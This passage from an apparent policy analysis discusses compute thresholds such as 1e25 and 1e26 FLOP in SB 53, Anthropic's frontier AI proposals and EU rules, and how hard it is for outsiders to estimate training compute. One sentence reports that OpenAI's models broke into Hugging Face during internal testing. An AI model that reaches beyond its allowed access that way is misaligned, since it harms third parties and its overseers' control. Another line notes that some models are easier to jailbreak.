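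Even the number of existing models above 1e26 FLOP was unsettled when the two made their forecast. In April 2025 they cited Epoch data showing two such public models. Epoch's mid-2025 list also has two, Grok 3 and Opus 4, but Anthropic didn't release Opus 4 until May. The earlier count must therefore have included a model, possibly GPT-4.5, that Epoch later put below 1e26 FLOP or didn't give an estimate for.

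Because fixed thresholds cover more models each year, Kumar and Manning also considered a moving one, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But an outsider applying this rule would depend heavily on the estimate for that one run. If Grok 3 took 4.6e26 FLOP, the threshold is 4.6e25, and six models on Epoch's list are above it. If Grok 3 took 3.0e26, as Musk's "10X" remark implies, the threshold falls to 3.0e25, which puts five more models above it and Grok-2 exactly on it.

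### Where to draw the line

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would apply only to developers whose models take more than 1e25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested cutoffs for revenue or for research and capital spending.

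The lower threshold would make leading models easier to classify from outside. Epoch's estimate for Opus 4, graded Speculative, gives a 58% chance that the model exceeds 1e26 FLOP but a 90% chance that it exceeds 1e25. Smaller models would then be the hard ones to classify, though the financial criteria would exempt those made by small companies, whatever their compute.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, so a rule that covered only individual models above that threshold would miss them. SB 53 partly avoids this by also defining who counts as a developer. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a single model above the threshold, and the strictest duties apply if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An outsider may therefore be able to classify a company without classifying each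 of its models.

Critics doubt that compute identifies the right models even if developers report it accurately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53's threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. It also warned that better algorithms could bring more dangerous models below 1e26 FLOP. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its proposal and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense.

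The main argument for keeping compute as the legal measure is that a developer can calculate it without first agreeing with a regulator on what makes a model dangerous. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds give it a clear scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be improved. That scope is clear mainly to companies, because they have the training records. An outsider who estimates 8e25 FLOP for a closed model can't tell whether the company was right to treat it as exempt.

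That is a good reason to give regulators access to the records, but a weaker reason to abandon the threshold. The EU already requires developers to document how they estimated their compute. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its size or the data it uses, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. An outside estimate could prompt either kind of inquiry even if it can't show which side of the threshold the model is on.

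Finding an undeclared training run is harder than checking a reported total, and outside estimates mostly cover models the public already knows about. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53's safety duties to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Outsiders would have even less evidence about the compute used for models at those stages.

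California may move away from relying on a single threshold. When Sam McCandlish disclosed Anthropic's compute limit, he cited a recent California review, probably the one the state released in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes that review's recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Separately, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

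Independent testing wouldn't necessarily make compute figures public. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to unredacted risk reports but forbid them from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. So an evaluator who knew that a published estimate put a model on the wrong side of the threshold might be unable to correct it.
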